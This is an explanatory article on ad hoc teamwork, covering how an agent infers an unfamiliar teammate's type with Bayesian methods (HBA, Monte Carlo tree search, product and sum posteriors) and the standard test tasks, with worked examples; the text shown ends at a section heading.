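# Predicting and communicating with unfamiliar teammates in ad hoc teamwork

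## What is ad hoc teamwork, and why predict a teammate?

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent (a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) that cooperates well with teammates it has never met. People do this routinely. For example, a footballer abroad can join a pick-up match with strangers whose language she does not speak and, within minutes, have some idea of who is fast, who never passes and where she would be most useful. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) use this case as their model in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They suggest that a talented newcomer will probably play in the centre of the field among weaker players, but may look for a supporting role among stronger ones. She may also pass precisely early on to show the others what she is good at.

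Their paper challenged AI researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to 2005 work by Bowling and McCracken and credits the 2010 paper with formally defining it. The problem has practical importance because robots from several manufacturers may arrive at the same disaster site, as *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) notes of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. Without a common protocol, these robots may not share which areas they have already searched, or may get in each other's way.

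### Three assumptions

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions, which *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still uses.

The first is that there is no prior coordination. The ad hoc agent is the one agent the designer controls, and papers also call it the "learner" or "ego agent". It cannot agree on roles or train with its teammates before the task begins. It can still bring general rules or past experience to the task, just as a footballer can guess that a fast stranger will make a good striker. Its teammates may already know one another well, which leaves the ad hoc agent as the only newcomer.

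Second, the ad hoc agent has no control over its teammates. It can influence them, for example by making a well-timed run to draw a pass, but they respond according to their own existing rules. Some teammates learn as they play, and the ad hoc agent cannot change how they learn either.

The last assumption is that teammates have a common objective, though definitions of this differ slightly. Stone and colleagues describe goals that match perfectly, whereas Mirsky and colleagues also allow private goals, such as a forward's bonus for scoring, as long as they do not conflict with the team's. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork experiments, uses the narrower definition, with a single reward shared by the whole team.

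Ad hoc teamwork differs from the more common practice of training a whole team together. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents improve together by trial and error, and the designer can adjust every one of them. The team can settle on almost any habits, because each member learns to expect them. Mirsky and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents that perform well with the teammates they trained with often perform poorly with unseen ones. The designer of an ad hoc agent has to take the teammates as "given and inalterable", in the words of Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues.

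### Policies, types and the objective

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The ad hoc agent and its teammates each follow one, but the ad hoc agent cannot observe a teammate's policy directly. Many methods therefore start with a set of types, each of which is a complete policy that the teammate might be following. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, stress that a type must be complete, meaning that it takes in the history of the interaction and assigns a probability to every action open to the teammate. The description "defensive player" becomes a type only when it is specified as a program that plays defensively. The agent can then use Bayesian inference to work out which types fit the actions it has seen.

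The return is the total reward that the team collects in an episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted (counted for less). The best response to a fixed teammate is the policy that earns the highest return with that teammate, so it depends on who the teammate is.

An ad hoc agent, however, has to do well with many partners. Researchers test it on held-out teammates, which it never met in training. Call these teammates' policies τ₁ to τₖ, and let J(π, τ) stand for the return that the team can expect when the ad hoc agent follows policy π and its teammate follows τ. The designer looks for the π that makes this average as high as possible:

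(1/k) × [J(π, τ₁) + J(π, τ₂) + … + J(π, τₖ)]

*JaxAHT* defines the objective this way, weighting each held-out teammate equally. A low return can come from a poor ad hoc agent or a weak teammate, so the library divides each return by the best-response return for that teammate. A score of 1 means the agent did as well with that teammate as the best possible partner would. The library uses an estimate of the best-response return because exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large tasks, and some ad hoc agents have exceeded that estimate.

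In the original challenge, Stone and colleagues proposed a similar test, which involves drawing a competent team at random from a pool, replacing one member with the candidate and recording the team's score. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and that set of tasks. This qualification matters for nearly every result in the field, because an agent that excels with one pool of partners may do badly with another.

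### When a prediction is worth having

Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. Each can carry onions to the pot or fetch plates, and both must choose at the same time. The invented numbers below are the team's return.

| | Teammate carries onions | Teammate fetches plates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ad hoc agent carries onions** | 2 | 10 |
| **Ad hoc agent fetches plates** | 10 | 0 |

The ad hoc agent should do the task its teammate doesn't choose. If it thinks its teammate is equally likely to choose either task, carrying onions earns 6 on average and fetching plates earns 5, so it carries onions. An agent that could always predict its teammate's choice would earn 10 every time, which is 4 more than the average without prediction.

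Imperfect prediction raises the return less than perfect prediction does, and sometimes not at all. Let p be the probability that the teammate carries onions. Carrying onions then earns 2p + 10(1 − p) on average, and fetching plates earns 10p. Fetching plates is better only when p exceeds 10/18, or about 0.56. Evidence that moves the agent's belief from 0.50 to 0.55 therefore makes the prediction more accurate without changing the agent's action or its return.

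In a different kitchen, the ad hoc agent stands beside the onions and a long way from the plates:

| | Teammate carries onions | Teammate fetches plates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ad hoc agent carries onions** | 6 | 10 |
| **Ad hoc agent fetches plates** | 4 | 3 |

Carrying onions is now better in both columns, so the ad hoc agent should do it whatever its teammate does, even though the teammate's choice still greatly affects the team's payoff. If the teammate is equally likely to make either choice, the expected payoff is 8 whether or not the agent can predict that choice, so prediction provides no benefit. A test built on a task like this could not distinguish an agent that understands its teammates from one that ignores them.

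The first kitchen also shows why a team that trained together can fail with strangers. There are two equally good ways to divide the work. A team whose first cook always carries the onions is following a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if all partners share it. A second team, trained separately, may learn to have its first cook fetch the plates instead. Each team earns 10 on its own. But if the first cook of one team is paired with the second cook of the other, both carry onions or both fetch plates, for a return of 2 or 0. Testing agents with partners from separate training runs is called cross-play.

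Misjudging the other player does less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows one half of an optimal pair of strategies loses nothing if the opponent follows the other half of a different optimal pair, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge*. An opponent's mistakes can only help the player. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compare the competitive and cooperative cases using two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to join it in reaching the best outcome, worth 8, but the human errs and the agent gets 1, the worst result in the game.

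Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, went beyond such toy examples and measured how much a wrong prediction hurts performance in pursuit, a long-established test task. Four predators chase one randomly moving prey on a grid whose edges wrap around. They capture it by blocking all four of its neighbouring squares, so no predator can succeed alone. Every agent sees where the others are, all of them move at once, and the score is the number of steps to capture.

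In one experiment, an ad hoc agent joined three teammates to capture prey on a five-by-five grid. The teammates were "teammate-aware": they gave up a nearby square to a more distant colleague and assumed that others would do the same for them. When the agent planned with the correct model of these teammates, the team captured the prey in an average of 5.7 to 5.9 steps over 1,000 runs, depending on the planning method. When the agent copied its teammates without planning, the team needed 7.4 steps. The team did worse still, taking about 9.9 steps, when the agent planned on the false assumption that its teammates were "greedy", each heading for the nearest free square beside the prey.

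The penalty for a wrong model was small when teammates chose their actions partly at random. Barrett, Stone and Kraus attribute this to the different random behaviours often leading to the same moves, and to plans for erratic partners having to allow for unexpected moves anyway.

An agent can use a model of a teammate in two ways, according to Albrecht and Stone. If the model predicts individual actions, the agent can use those predictions in planning to look for its own best response. If the model predicts only a broad class of behaviour, the agent can choose a ready-made strategy that it knows works with that class.

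### The other test tasks

Three more tasks turn up again and again alongside pursuit, and *JaxAHT* still treats them as the standard benchmarks.

In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each food item has a numerical level. A group can collect an item only if its members stand next to it, choose the "load" action at the same time, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) describes a task in which no single agent can collect some of the items, so an agent that walks to the wrong item may wait there for help that never comes.

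Overcooked is a simplified version of a video game about a restaurant kitchen. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and serve it, which earns every player a reward of 20. The kitchen's layout determines how the players need to coordinate. In one cramped layout they mostly have to avoid collisions, while in another neither player can serve a soup without the other's help.

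Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight information tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong play and scores zero if it loses them all.

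Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 cards it needs by colour and rank. Players therefore also draw inferences from which card a teammate hints about and when. Agents that train together can develop extreme conventions of this kind. Carroll and colleagues mention a team in which the hint "red" or "yellow" came to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have understood at once.

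### With and without communication

The tasks also differ in whether teammates can send each other messages. In the version of Pursuit above they cannot, so a predator can learn about the others only by watching them move. In Hanabi they can, and the rules fix in advance what each message literally means. Mirsky and colleagues add a harder case, in which teammates communicate using a protocol that the ad hoc agent has to learn during the task. Agents built on language models can address a stranger in ordinary language, and *The Collaboration Gap* tests whether this is enough for them to cooperate without an agreed protocol.

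*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes two lines of work on unfamiliar teammates: one predicts their policies from observed behaviour, and the other improves cooperation through communication. The two kitchens suggest that these are closely related. An agent with no idea what its teammate will do should be willing to give up as much as 4 units of return for an honest answer to "onions or plates?" in the first kitchen, but none in the second, where the answer would not increase its return.

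## How does an agent infer a teammate's type and act on it?

In the first kitchen above, the best task for the ad hoc agent depended on p, the probability that its teammate would carry onions. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) is a general method for estimating such probabilities from a teammate's past actions and choosing an action in response. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first published the method in 2013 and set it out in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). The designer supplies a list of types and a prior, which gives each type a probability before the task begins. The agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule each time it sees the teammate act. It then plans its next action by considering all the types, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

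The name refers to work by John Harsanyi and Richard Bellman. In 1967, Harsanyi introduced types into game theory to represent what one player knows and the others do not. Bellman's 1957 optimality equation defines the value of an action as its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation.

### The stochastic Bayesian game

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe the agent's situation as a stochastic Bayesian game. The game has a set of states, some of which end the task. In a task where agents collect food on a grid, for example, each arrangement of agents and food is a state. Each player has a type that only it knows. In each state, all players act at the same time. The probability that a player chooses a given action depends on its type and on the history of states and actions so far. The players then receive payoffs, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend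 on the old state and the actions taken.

The ad hoc agent knows the rules of this game and sees everyone's actions, but it does not know which types the other players can have or how the game assigns them. HBA instead uses the designer's list of possible types and the agent's posterior over that list.

A type can be as simple as "walk to the nearest food". *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) also allows types that learn during the game or react to what the ad hoc agent does. An expert may write the types by hand, or software may generate them from the task description or learn them from records of past teammates.

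### From observed actions to a posterior

Write H for the history and θ for a type. The posterior probability of a type is

Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) × L(H | θ) / [sum of P(θ′) × L(H | θ′) over every type θ′ on the list]

P(θ) is the prior. L(H | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a teammate of type θ would have taken the actions that the agent saw. The denominator is the same for every type and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. In the standard version of HBA, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each observed action:

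L(H | θ) = π(a₀ | H₀, θ) × π(a₁ | H₁, θ) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ)

Here a₀ is the teammate's first action and H₀ is the history before it, and so on up to the latest action, aₜ₋₁. The term π(a | H, θ) is the probability that a teammate of type θ takes action a after history H.

Suppose a teammate turns left or right at each junction. Type L goes left with probability 0.8 and type R goes left with probability 0.3, and the agent begins with a prior of 0.5 on each. The agent then sees the teammate turn left, left, right. Type L would produce that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and type R with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for L is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063), or about 0.67.

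| Actions seen so far | Posterior for type L | Probability that the next action is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Left | 0.727 | 0.664 |
| Left, left | 0.877 | 0.738 |
| Left, left, right | 0.670 | 0.635 |

The move to the right counts against L without ruling it out, since a teammate of that type goes right one time in five.

With several teammates, HBA keeps a separate posterior over each one's type and multiplies these to get the probability of any combination of types. This assumes that the types are independent. The teammates can still coordinate their behaviour, because each type can respond to the whole shared history.

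An agent can often identify a teammate's type from a few observations. Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 two-player games in which each player repeatedly chose between two actions. They gave HBA a list of ten computer-generated types that always included the other player's true type. HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20.

### What the expected policy leaves out

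The last column of the table comes from the expected policy, which averages the types' action probabilities, weighted by the posterior. After left, left, right, the expected probability of left is 0.670 × 0.8 + 0.330 × 0.3 = 0.635. Given the agent's beliefs, this is the exact probability that the teammate chooses left next. An agent with only one decision to make can use this figure and ignore the separate types.

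The expected policy can give the wrong probability for a sequence of two or more actions. For example, type L goes left twice in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and type R does so with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Weighting these by the posterior gives a probability of 0.459 that the teammate goes left on both of its next two moves. Squaring the expected policy's probability of going left, 0.635, gives only 0.403.

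Squaring is wrong here because it assumes the teammate draws a new type before every move. A teammate that keeps its type is more likely to go left again after going left once, because the first move is further evidence for type L. The agent can also reach the correct answer by updating its beliefs after each move. After one more left move, the posterior for L rises to 0.844 and the expected policy gives left a probability of 0.722. The product 0.635 × 0.722 is again 0.459.

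The two answers differ by Pr(L) × Pr(R) × (0.8 − 0.3)², or about 0.055. So the gap is largest when the agent is unsure which type its teammate is and the possible types behave very differently, and it is zero once the agent is certain.

A gap of this size can change a decision. Suppose one plan earns 10 if the teammate goes left both times and nothing otherwise, while a safe alternative earns 4.3. The first plan earns 4.59 on average, so the agent should choose it. Using the squared figure, the agent would estimate 4.03 and choose the safe alternative instead.

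For other plans, the two calculations agree. If the team earns one point each time the teammate goes left, both give an expected total of 1.27 over two moves. The expected policy can give the wrong value when a payoff depends on a combination of moves, or when the agent can use the first move to decide how to respond to the second.

### Planning, and the value of finding out

HBA gives each of the agent's available actions a an expected payoff E. With one teammate, whose possible actions are written b, the formulas are

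E(a | H) = sum over θ of Pr(θ | H) × [sum over b of π(b | H, θ) × Q(a, b | H)]

Q(a, b | H) = sum over s′ of T(s, a, b, s′) × [u(s, a, b) + γ × max over a′ of E(a′ | H′)]

Q(a, b | H) is the long-term payoff if the agent takes action a while the teammate takes action b. The current state is s, and T is the probability that these actions lead to the next state s′. The immediate payoff is u, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. H′ is the history H with a, b and s′ added, and a′ is the agent's next action. HBA chooses the action with the highest E and breaks ties at random.

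Each formula contains the other, so expanding them gives a tree of every possible future. Albrecht and colleagues recompute the posterior for each imagined history in that tree, whereas the original definition by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy held the posterior fixed at its current value while the agent looked ahead. In the junction example, recomputing the posterior gives 0.459 and holding it fixed gives 0.403.

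Only the version that recomputes the posterior can calculate the value of information. Suppose that, after seeing left, left, right, the agent must commit to one of two jobs. Job A gives a reward of 10 with a type L teammate and 0 with type R, and job B gives the reverse. If the agent commits now, it should choose A, for an expected reward of 6.70.

Alternatively, the agent can watch one more move. If the teammate goes left, the posterior for L rises to 0.844 and job A is worth 8.44. If the teammate goes right, the posterior for L falls to 0.367, so the agent switches to job B, which is worth 6.33. The average value, weighted by the probability of each move, is 7.67, so the agent should wait if the delay itself reduces the reward by less than 0.97. If the agent planned with a fixed posterior, it would predict choosing job A after either move and assign no value to waiting.

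An agent can sometimes do better by choosing an option that looks worse on average, because of what it can learn from it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives an example with an unknown payoff rather than an unknown teammate. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, which the agent currently estimates at about 0.47. With a discount factor of 0.95, the uncertain option is slightly better over the long run (10.088 against 10.084), because the agent can keep choosing it if it turns out well and abandon it if not.

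HBA therefore needs no separate rule for exploration. Many learning agents explore by occasionally acting at random, but Albrecht and Stone point out that this ignores the risk of influencing the other agent in unintended ways. For example, one of the types in the 78 games cooperates until the other player deviates from an expected sequence, then switches permanently to a defensive strategy. A random action could trigger this switch and hurt the agent's results for the rest of the game. A planner that includes this type among its hypotheses can weigh that loss against what it would learn from the action.

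However, the method can only estimate the value of information about types on its list, and a planner that looks just a few moves ahead does not count benefits that come later. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate exploration may still be worthwhile in these cases.

The main obstacle to full planning is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. In level-based foraging, each agent can move in four directions or "load", so two agents have 25 joint actions at every step. Looking ten steps ahead involves about 95 trillion sequences, and a third agent multiplies that number by almost ten million.

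The simplest remedy is to stop expanding the tree at a fixed depth, as Albrecht and colleagues did in their small games. Albrecht and Stone describe another remedy, by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, in which the planner allows for one change of belief and then holds its beliefs constant. This would be enough in the example of the two jobs, where the agent makes only one further observation.

### Sampling futures instead of listing them

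Monte Carlo tree search replaces the full tree with a large number of simulated futures, and concentrates them on the actions that look promising. Albrecht and Stone credit Barrett, Stone and Kraus with adapting it to uncertain teammates in their pursuit experiments. The underlying algorithm, UCT, keeps an average return for every action it has tried after every history in its tree. When a simulation reaches a history in the tree, the agent's next action is the one with the highest value of

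average return of a + c × √(ln N / Nₐ)

N is the number of simulations that have reached this history, and Nₐ is the number that then tried action a. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant c scales that term.

The planner starts each simulation by drawing a type from the current posterior. It chooses the agent's actions with the formula above and draws the teammate's actions from the sampled type. When the simulation goes beyond the existing tree, the planner adds one new history to the tree and continues with a simple default policy. It uses the return to update the averages for the agent's actions along the path. When time runs out, the agent's next action is the one with the highest average return or, in some versions, the most visits.

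The planner must keep the same sampled type until the simulation ends. Suppose it runs 1,000 simulations after the teammate has gone left, left, right. About 670 have type L and 330 have type R. The teammate goes left next in about 536 of the first group and 99 of the second. Of these 635 simulations, 84% have type L, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after one more left. The teammate goes left again in about 459, which matches the correct probability of 0.459 for two lefts in a row. If the planner drew a new type at every step, the teammate would go left twice in only about 403.

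The simulations thus have the same effect as applying Bayes' rule, without calculating posteriors inside the tree. Guez and colleagues call this root sampling, and they proved that it produces each future with the same probability as a search that updates its beliefs at every step. With unlimited simulations, the search converges on the best possible policy for an agent with those beliefs. Their proof concerns unknown environments, but an agent can treat a teammate's hidden type in the same way as an environment's hidden rules.

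Root sampling works only if the agent's own simulated actions do not depend on the sampled type. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this condition in its version of the proof. Suppose that, in the example of the two jobs, the planner chose job A whenever it sampled type L and job B whenever it sampled type R. It would estimate that committing now earns 10, but the real agent cannot see the type and can expect only 6.70.

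Mirsky and colleagues note that this kind of tree search also requires explicit models of how each type behaves, since the planner has to draw teammates' actions from them.

An agent can plan with only a few hundred simulations per move. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, an agent played level-based foraging with one teammate on a ten-by-ten grid and ran 300 simulations per move, each up to 100 steps long. When its list of possible types included the teammate's true type, correctly specified, the pair collected all five items within 100 steps in 98% of 500 tasks. With two teammates, ten items, a 15-by-15 grid and 500 simulations per move, the team collected every item within 150 steps in 79% of tasks.

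Planning is harder when the agent cannot see the whole state or its teammates' actions. In *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023) start each simulation by sampling a possible state, and a possible history and a policy for the other agents, and keep that policy throughout the simulation. To guide the search, their program plays the known policies together in simulated episodes before the task and records which ones do well with which types. During the search, it uses those policies to suggest actions and to estimate the value of positions where a simulation stops.

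With 20 seconds per move, this search reached about 13 steps ahead, compared with about 5 for the baseline, which was adapted from an earlier method. It achieved higher returns than the baseline in every test environment, the largest of which had about 10¹⁴ states. Adding types does not slow each simulation, but the agent may need more samples to represent its beliefs accurately. Most tests used only four or five types, though the method also did well with 15 in the two environments where that number was tested.

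### Early tests in foraging and with people

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested HBA in level-based foraging, with three players and eight foods on a ten-by-ten grid. They gave it four hand-written types, such as one that always heads for the closest food and one that heads for the closest food it can load. None of these types exactly matched the real teammates, which either followed the same four rules with a limited range of sight or used one of two learning algorithms. Each teammate also had a 20% chance of being "defective", which meant switching at random between behaviours.

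The three rival algorithms had no list of possible types. Two of them, JAL and CJAL, counted how often the other players took each action in each state, and the third, WoLF-PHC, adjusted its own strategy without modelling the other players. Over 1,000 runs, HBA completed 83% of the tasks, while its rivals completed between 73% and 75%. Its payoff per time step in completed tasks was more than twice theirs, and more than three times theirs when HBA gave extra weight to recent actions.

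Part of this advantage must come from the list of types, since HBA started with rules close to those that many of its teammates used, while its rivals had to learn from scratch. Six people each completed all 1,000 games and were more efficient than even a version of HBA that had the correct types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's much greater ability to plan ahead.

They also tested HBA with 427 visitors to the Royal Society's 2012 Summer Science Exhibition, aged 9 to 72, with an average age of about 17. Of these, 241 played rock-paper-scissors and 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each person played two 20-round matches, one against HBA and one against a rival algorithm, without knowing which was which.

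In rock-paper-scissors, HBA's list of types included "copy the opponent's last move" and "repeat a move unless it has just lost". Its win rate was 53.71%, against 43.98% for JAL, although the difference in their average total payoffs was not statistically significant. HBA estimated that people changed their behaviour about every two and a half rounds, and it recognised these changes faster than JAL did. Because the game is purely competitive, these results are evidence that HBA could anticipate people but little evidence that it could cooperate with them.

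The Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to teamwork. If both players cooperate, they earn 3 each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. One type on HBA's list was tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds with such a partner, constant cooperation earns 30 and constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. HBA planned up to ten rounds ahead in this game, far enough to account for that difference.

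In over 28% of matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with CJAL, the algorithm HBA was compared with in this game. HBA's average payoff was statistically indistinguishable from CJAL's, but the two players' combined payoff was significantly higher with HBA. HBA used the simpler form of planning, which averages over the types using the current posterior for every future round, so the cooperation did not depend on accounting for the value of information about the partner.

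## When are beliefs about types correct?

HBA chooses its actions using its posterior over types, so a wrong posterior can lead to a bad action even when the planning is perfect. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two ways these beliefs can be correct. The agent may predict its teammate's future actions correctly, or its posterior may match the true probabilities of the teammate's types. The second standard is stricter, because an agent can predict actions correctly without matching those probabilities.

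### A teammate that keeps one type

The likelihood in the previous section multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, and Albrecht and colleagues call the resulting belief the product posterior. They prove that an agent using it comes to predict future play correctly under three conditions: the teammate keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every type on the list has a prior above zero. More exactly, for any error ε, however small, there is a time after which every future course of the game that could really happen satisfies

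(1 − ε) × P_agent ≤ P_true ≤ (1 + ε) × P_agent

P_true is the real probability of that course, and P_agent is the probability the agent assigns to it. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games, which have no changing state. Albrecht and colleagues treat the environment as an extra player whose actions are the state changes, so the theorem applies.

A simple inequality shows why the agent cannot keep predicting badly. The probability it gives to the teammate's whole sequence of actions is an average over the types, weighted by the prior. With ten equally likely types, that average is never less than a tenth of the probability under the true type. If the agent gave each actual move 5% less than its true probability, its probability for the whole sequence would fall below that tenth after 45 moves, so an error of that size cannot persist. However, the theorem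 does not bound the number of moves needed for predictions to become accurate, and Albrecht and colleagues leave useful error bounds for a limited number of observations to future work.

An agent can predict its teammate's moves correctly without learning the teammate's type. In an example by Albrecht and colleagues, the agent and its teammate each choose between C and D. The teammate plays C whenever the agent played C in the previous round. If the agent played D, the teammate switches permanently to D with probability λ, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. If the agent always plays C, it predicts every move correctly, but its posterior stays at 0.5 for each type. If it plays D once and the teammate switches immediately, the posterior for λ = 0.5 rises to 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.83. The posterior then stops changing, because both types always play D after switching.

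The difference between the types is harmless while the agent keeps playing C, but it matters if the agent considers playing D, because the risk of permanent retaliation is five times as high with one type as with the other. The theorem covers only what will happen given how the agent actually behaves, and an agent may also need to know what would happen if it behaved differently. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) reports a related difficulty in unknown environments, where Bayes-optimal agents may fail to act optimally however long they play.

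### A teammate that changes type at random

Some teammates, such as the "defective" foragers in the previous section, have no fixed type. Suppose that at every step a teammate picks with equal probability between two types, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. A type's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to each observed action, so the first B permanently reduces the likelihood of "always A" to zero, and the first A does the same to "always B". Once the agent has seen both actions, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the posterior is undefined.

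Making the types slightly random does not solve the problem. If each type chooses its favourite action with probability 0.99, every A multiplies the odds on the "A" type by 99 and every B divides them by 99. After 53 As and 47 Bs, the agent would put the odds on the "A" type at nearly a trillion to one, although the next move is still equally likely to be A or B.

The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

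L(H | θ) = π(a₀ | H₀, θ) + π(a₁ | H₁, θ) + … + π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ)

Under the sum posterior, an action that a type rules out adds zero to that type's total, so the type keeps its evidence from earlier actions. After 53 As and 47 Bs, the posterior for "always A" is 0.53, close to the true value of 0.5.

This posterior can fail in a simpler case. Suppose the teammate always chooses A, and the list contains an "always A" type and a type that chooses A or B with equal probability. With equal priors, the two posteriors change as follows.

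| Actions seen so far | Product posterior for "always A" | Sum posterior for "always A" |
|---|---|---|
| A once | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A five times | 0.970 | 0.667 |
| A ten times | 0.999 | 0.667 |

Each A adds 1 to the total for "always A" and 0.5 to the total for the random type, so the sum posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3, although the correct probabilities are 1 and 0. The expected policy therefore gives A a probability of 0.833 instead of 1, however much evidence the agent sees.

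Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true probabilities if two quantities, average overlap and average stochasticity, fall to zero as play continues. The average overlap measures how much the types agree on the observed actions. Each step where at least two types allowed the observed action counts as the mean probability of that action across all the types, and other steps count as zero. The average stochasticity measures how random the types are, from 0 for types whose next action is always certain to 1 for types that choose uniformly. In the example above, the overlap is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 and the stochasticity is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, so the theorem does not apply.

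The types may overlap and act randomly early on, as long as their average overlap and average randomness both approach zero in the long run. A teammate that is learning often experiments at first and then settles down. Even so, Albrecht and colleagues argue that designers should avoid overlapping types, because similar types waste computation. This is hard to do in practice. In level-based foraging, for example, "go to the closest food" and "go to the closest food you can load" are different rules, but they produce the same move whenever the closest food is light enough to load.

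The convergence also relies on equal priors, which Albrecht and colleagues assume in their examples but do not list among the theorem's conditions. Evidence eventually outweighs the prior in the product posterior, but in the sum posterior the prior multiplies a total that grows at a steady rate, so its influence never fades. If an agent began with a prior of 0.9 on "always A" and played with the teammate that switches evenly between A and B, its belief in "always A" would settle near 0.9.

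With several teammates, the types may also depend on one another. Suppose one of two teammates plays A and the other plays B, and they swap roles at random. An agent with a separate posterior for each teammate will give each type a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.25 to every combination, including the two impossible ones in which both teammates play the same action. The correlated posterior avoids this by scoring whole combinations of types. It multiplies the probabilities of the teammates' actions at each step and adds up these products over time. It converges under the same conditions as the sum posterior, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Three teammates with ten possible types each need 1,000 probabilities instead of 30.

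### Does the prior matter?

HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds in the 78 two-player games. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) used the same games in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* to test whether the prior still matters. In each game, both players rank the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. They agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57.

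The researchers generated types in three ways. One method produced "leaders", "followers" and "triggers", which aim for a particular sequence of joint actions and differ in how they respond when the other player deviates. The other two methods used simulated evolution, one to breed decision trees, which respond to the other player's last three actions, and the other to breed small neural networks, which can also act at random. HBA played 100 rounds against one of the generated types, or 10,000 rounds against one of two algorithms that learned from HBA's past actions.

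Albrecht and colleagues compared ten priors. The baseline gave every type the same probability, and a control gave almost all the probability to a random half of the types. Four "value priors" favoured types that would yield high payoffs if HBA played optimally with them. These priors used HBA's payoff, the other player's payoff, their sum or their product. Each type's payoff was calculated over five rounds and raised to the tenth power, so a type with a payoff of 20 received about 18 times the prior probability of a type with a payoff of 15. The remaining four priors were set to minimise the expected loss from planning for the wrong type.

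The choice of prior often made a statistically significant difference to payoffs, even late in the match. Different priors led HBA to open with different actions. The other player adapted to those actions, so the match could still be on a different course long after HBA had identified its opponent.

The prior's effect depended on how far ahead HBA planned. An agent that plans far enough ahead can recognise that its opening was poor and change its play to get higher payoffs, which reduces the prior's influence. But planning a little further ahead sometimes increased that influence. Two types may behave alike in the near future and differently later, so an agent with a very short horizon opens the same way under any prior. An agent with a somewhat longer horizon takes the later difference into account and chooses its opening to suit the type its prior favours.

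The prior that favoured high payoffs for HBA consistently raised those payoffs compared with the equal prior. The prior that favoured high payoffs for the other player raised that player's payoffs and the players' combined payoff. The random control had no consistent effect, so the benefit did not come simply from concentrating on fewer types. Albrecht and colleagues compare favouring high payoffs to optimism, because HBA starts by acting as if its partner is promising and quickly corrects its beliefs if the partner is not.

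These results are only indirect evidence about teamwork, because the players in most of the games prefer different outcomes. If a team shares a single reward, the priors that favour HBA's payoff, the other player's payoff and the sum of the two are identical.

### When the true type is not on the list

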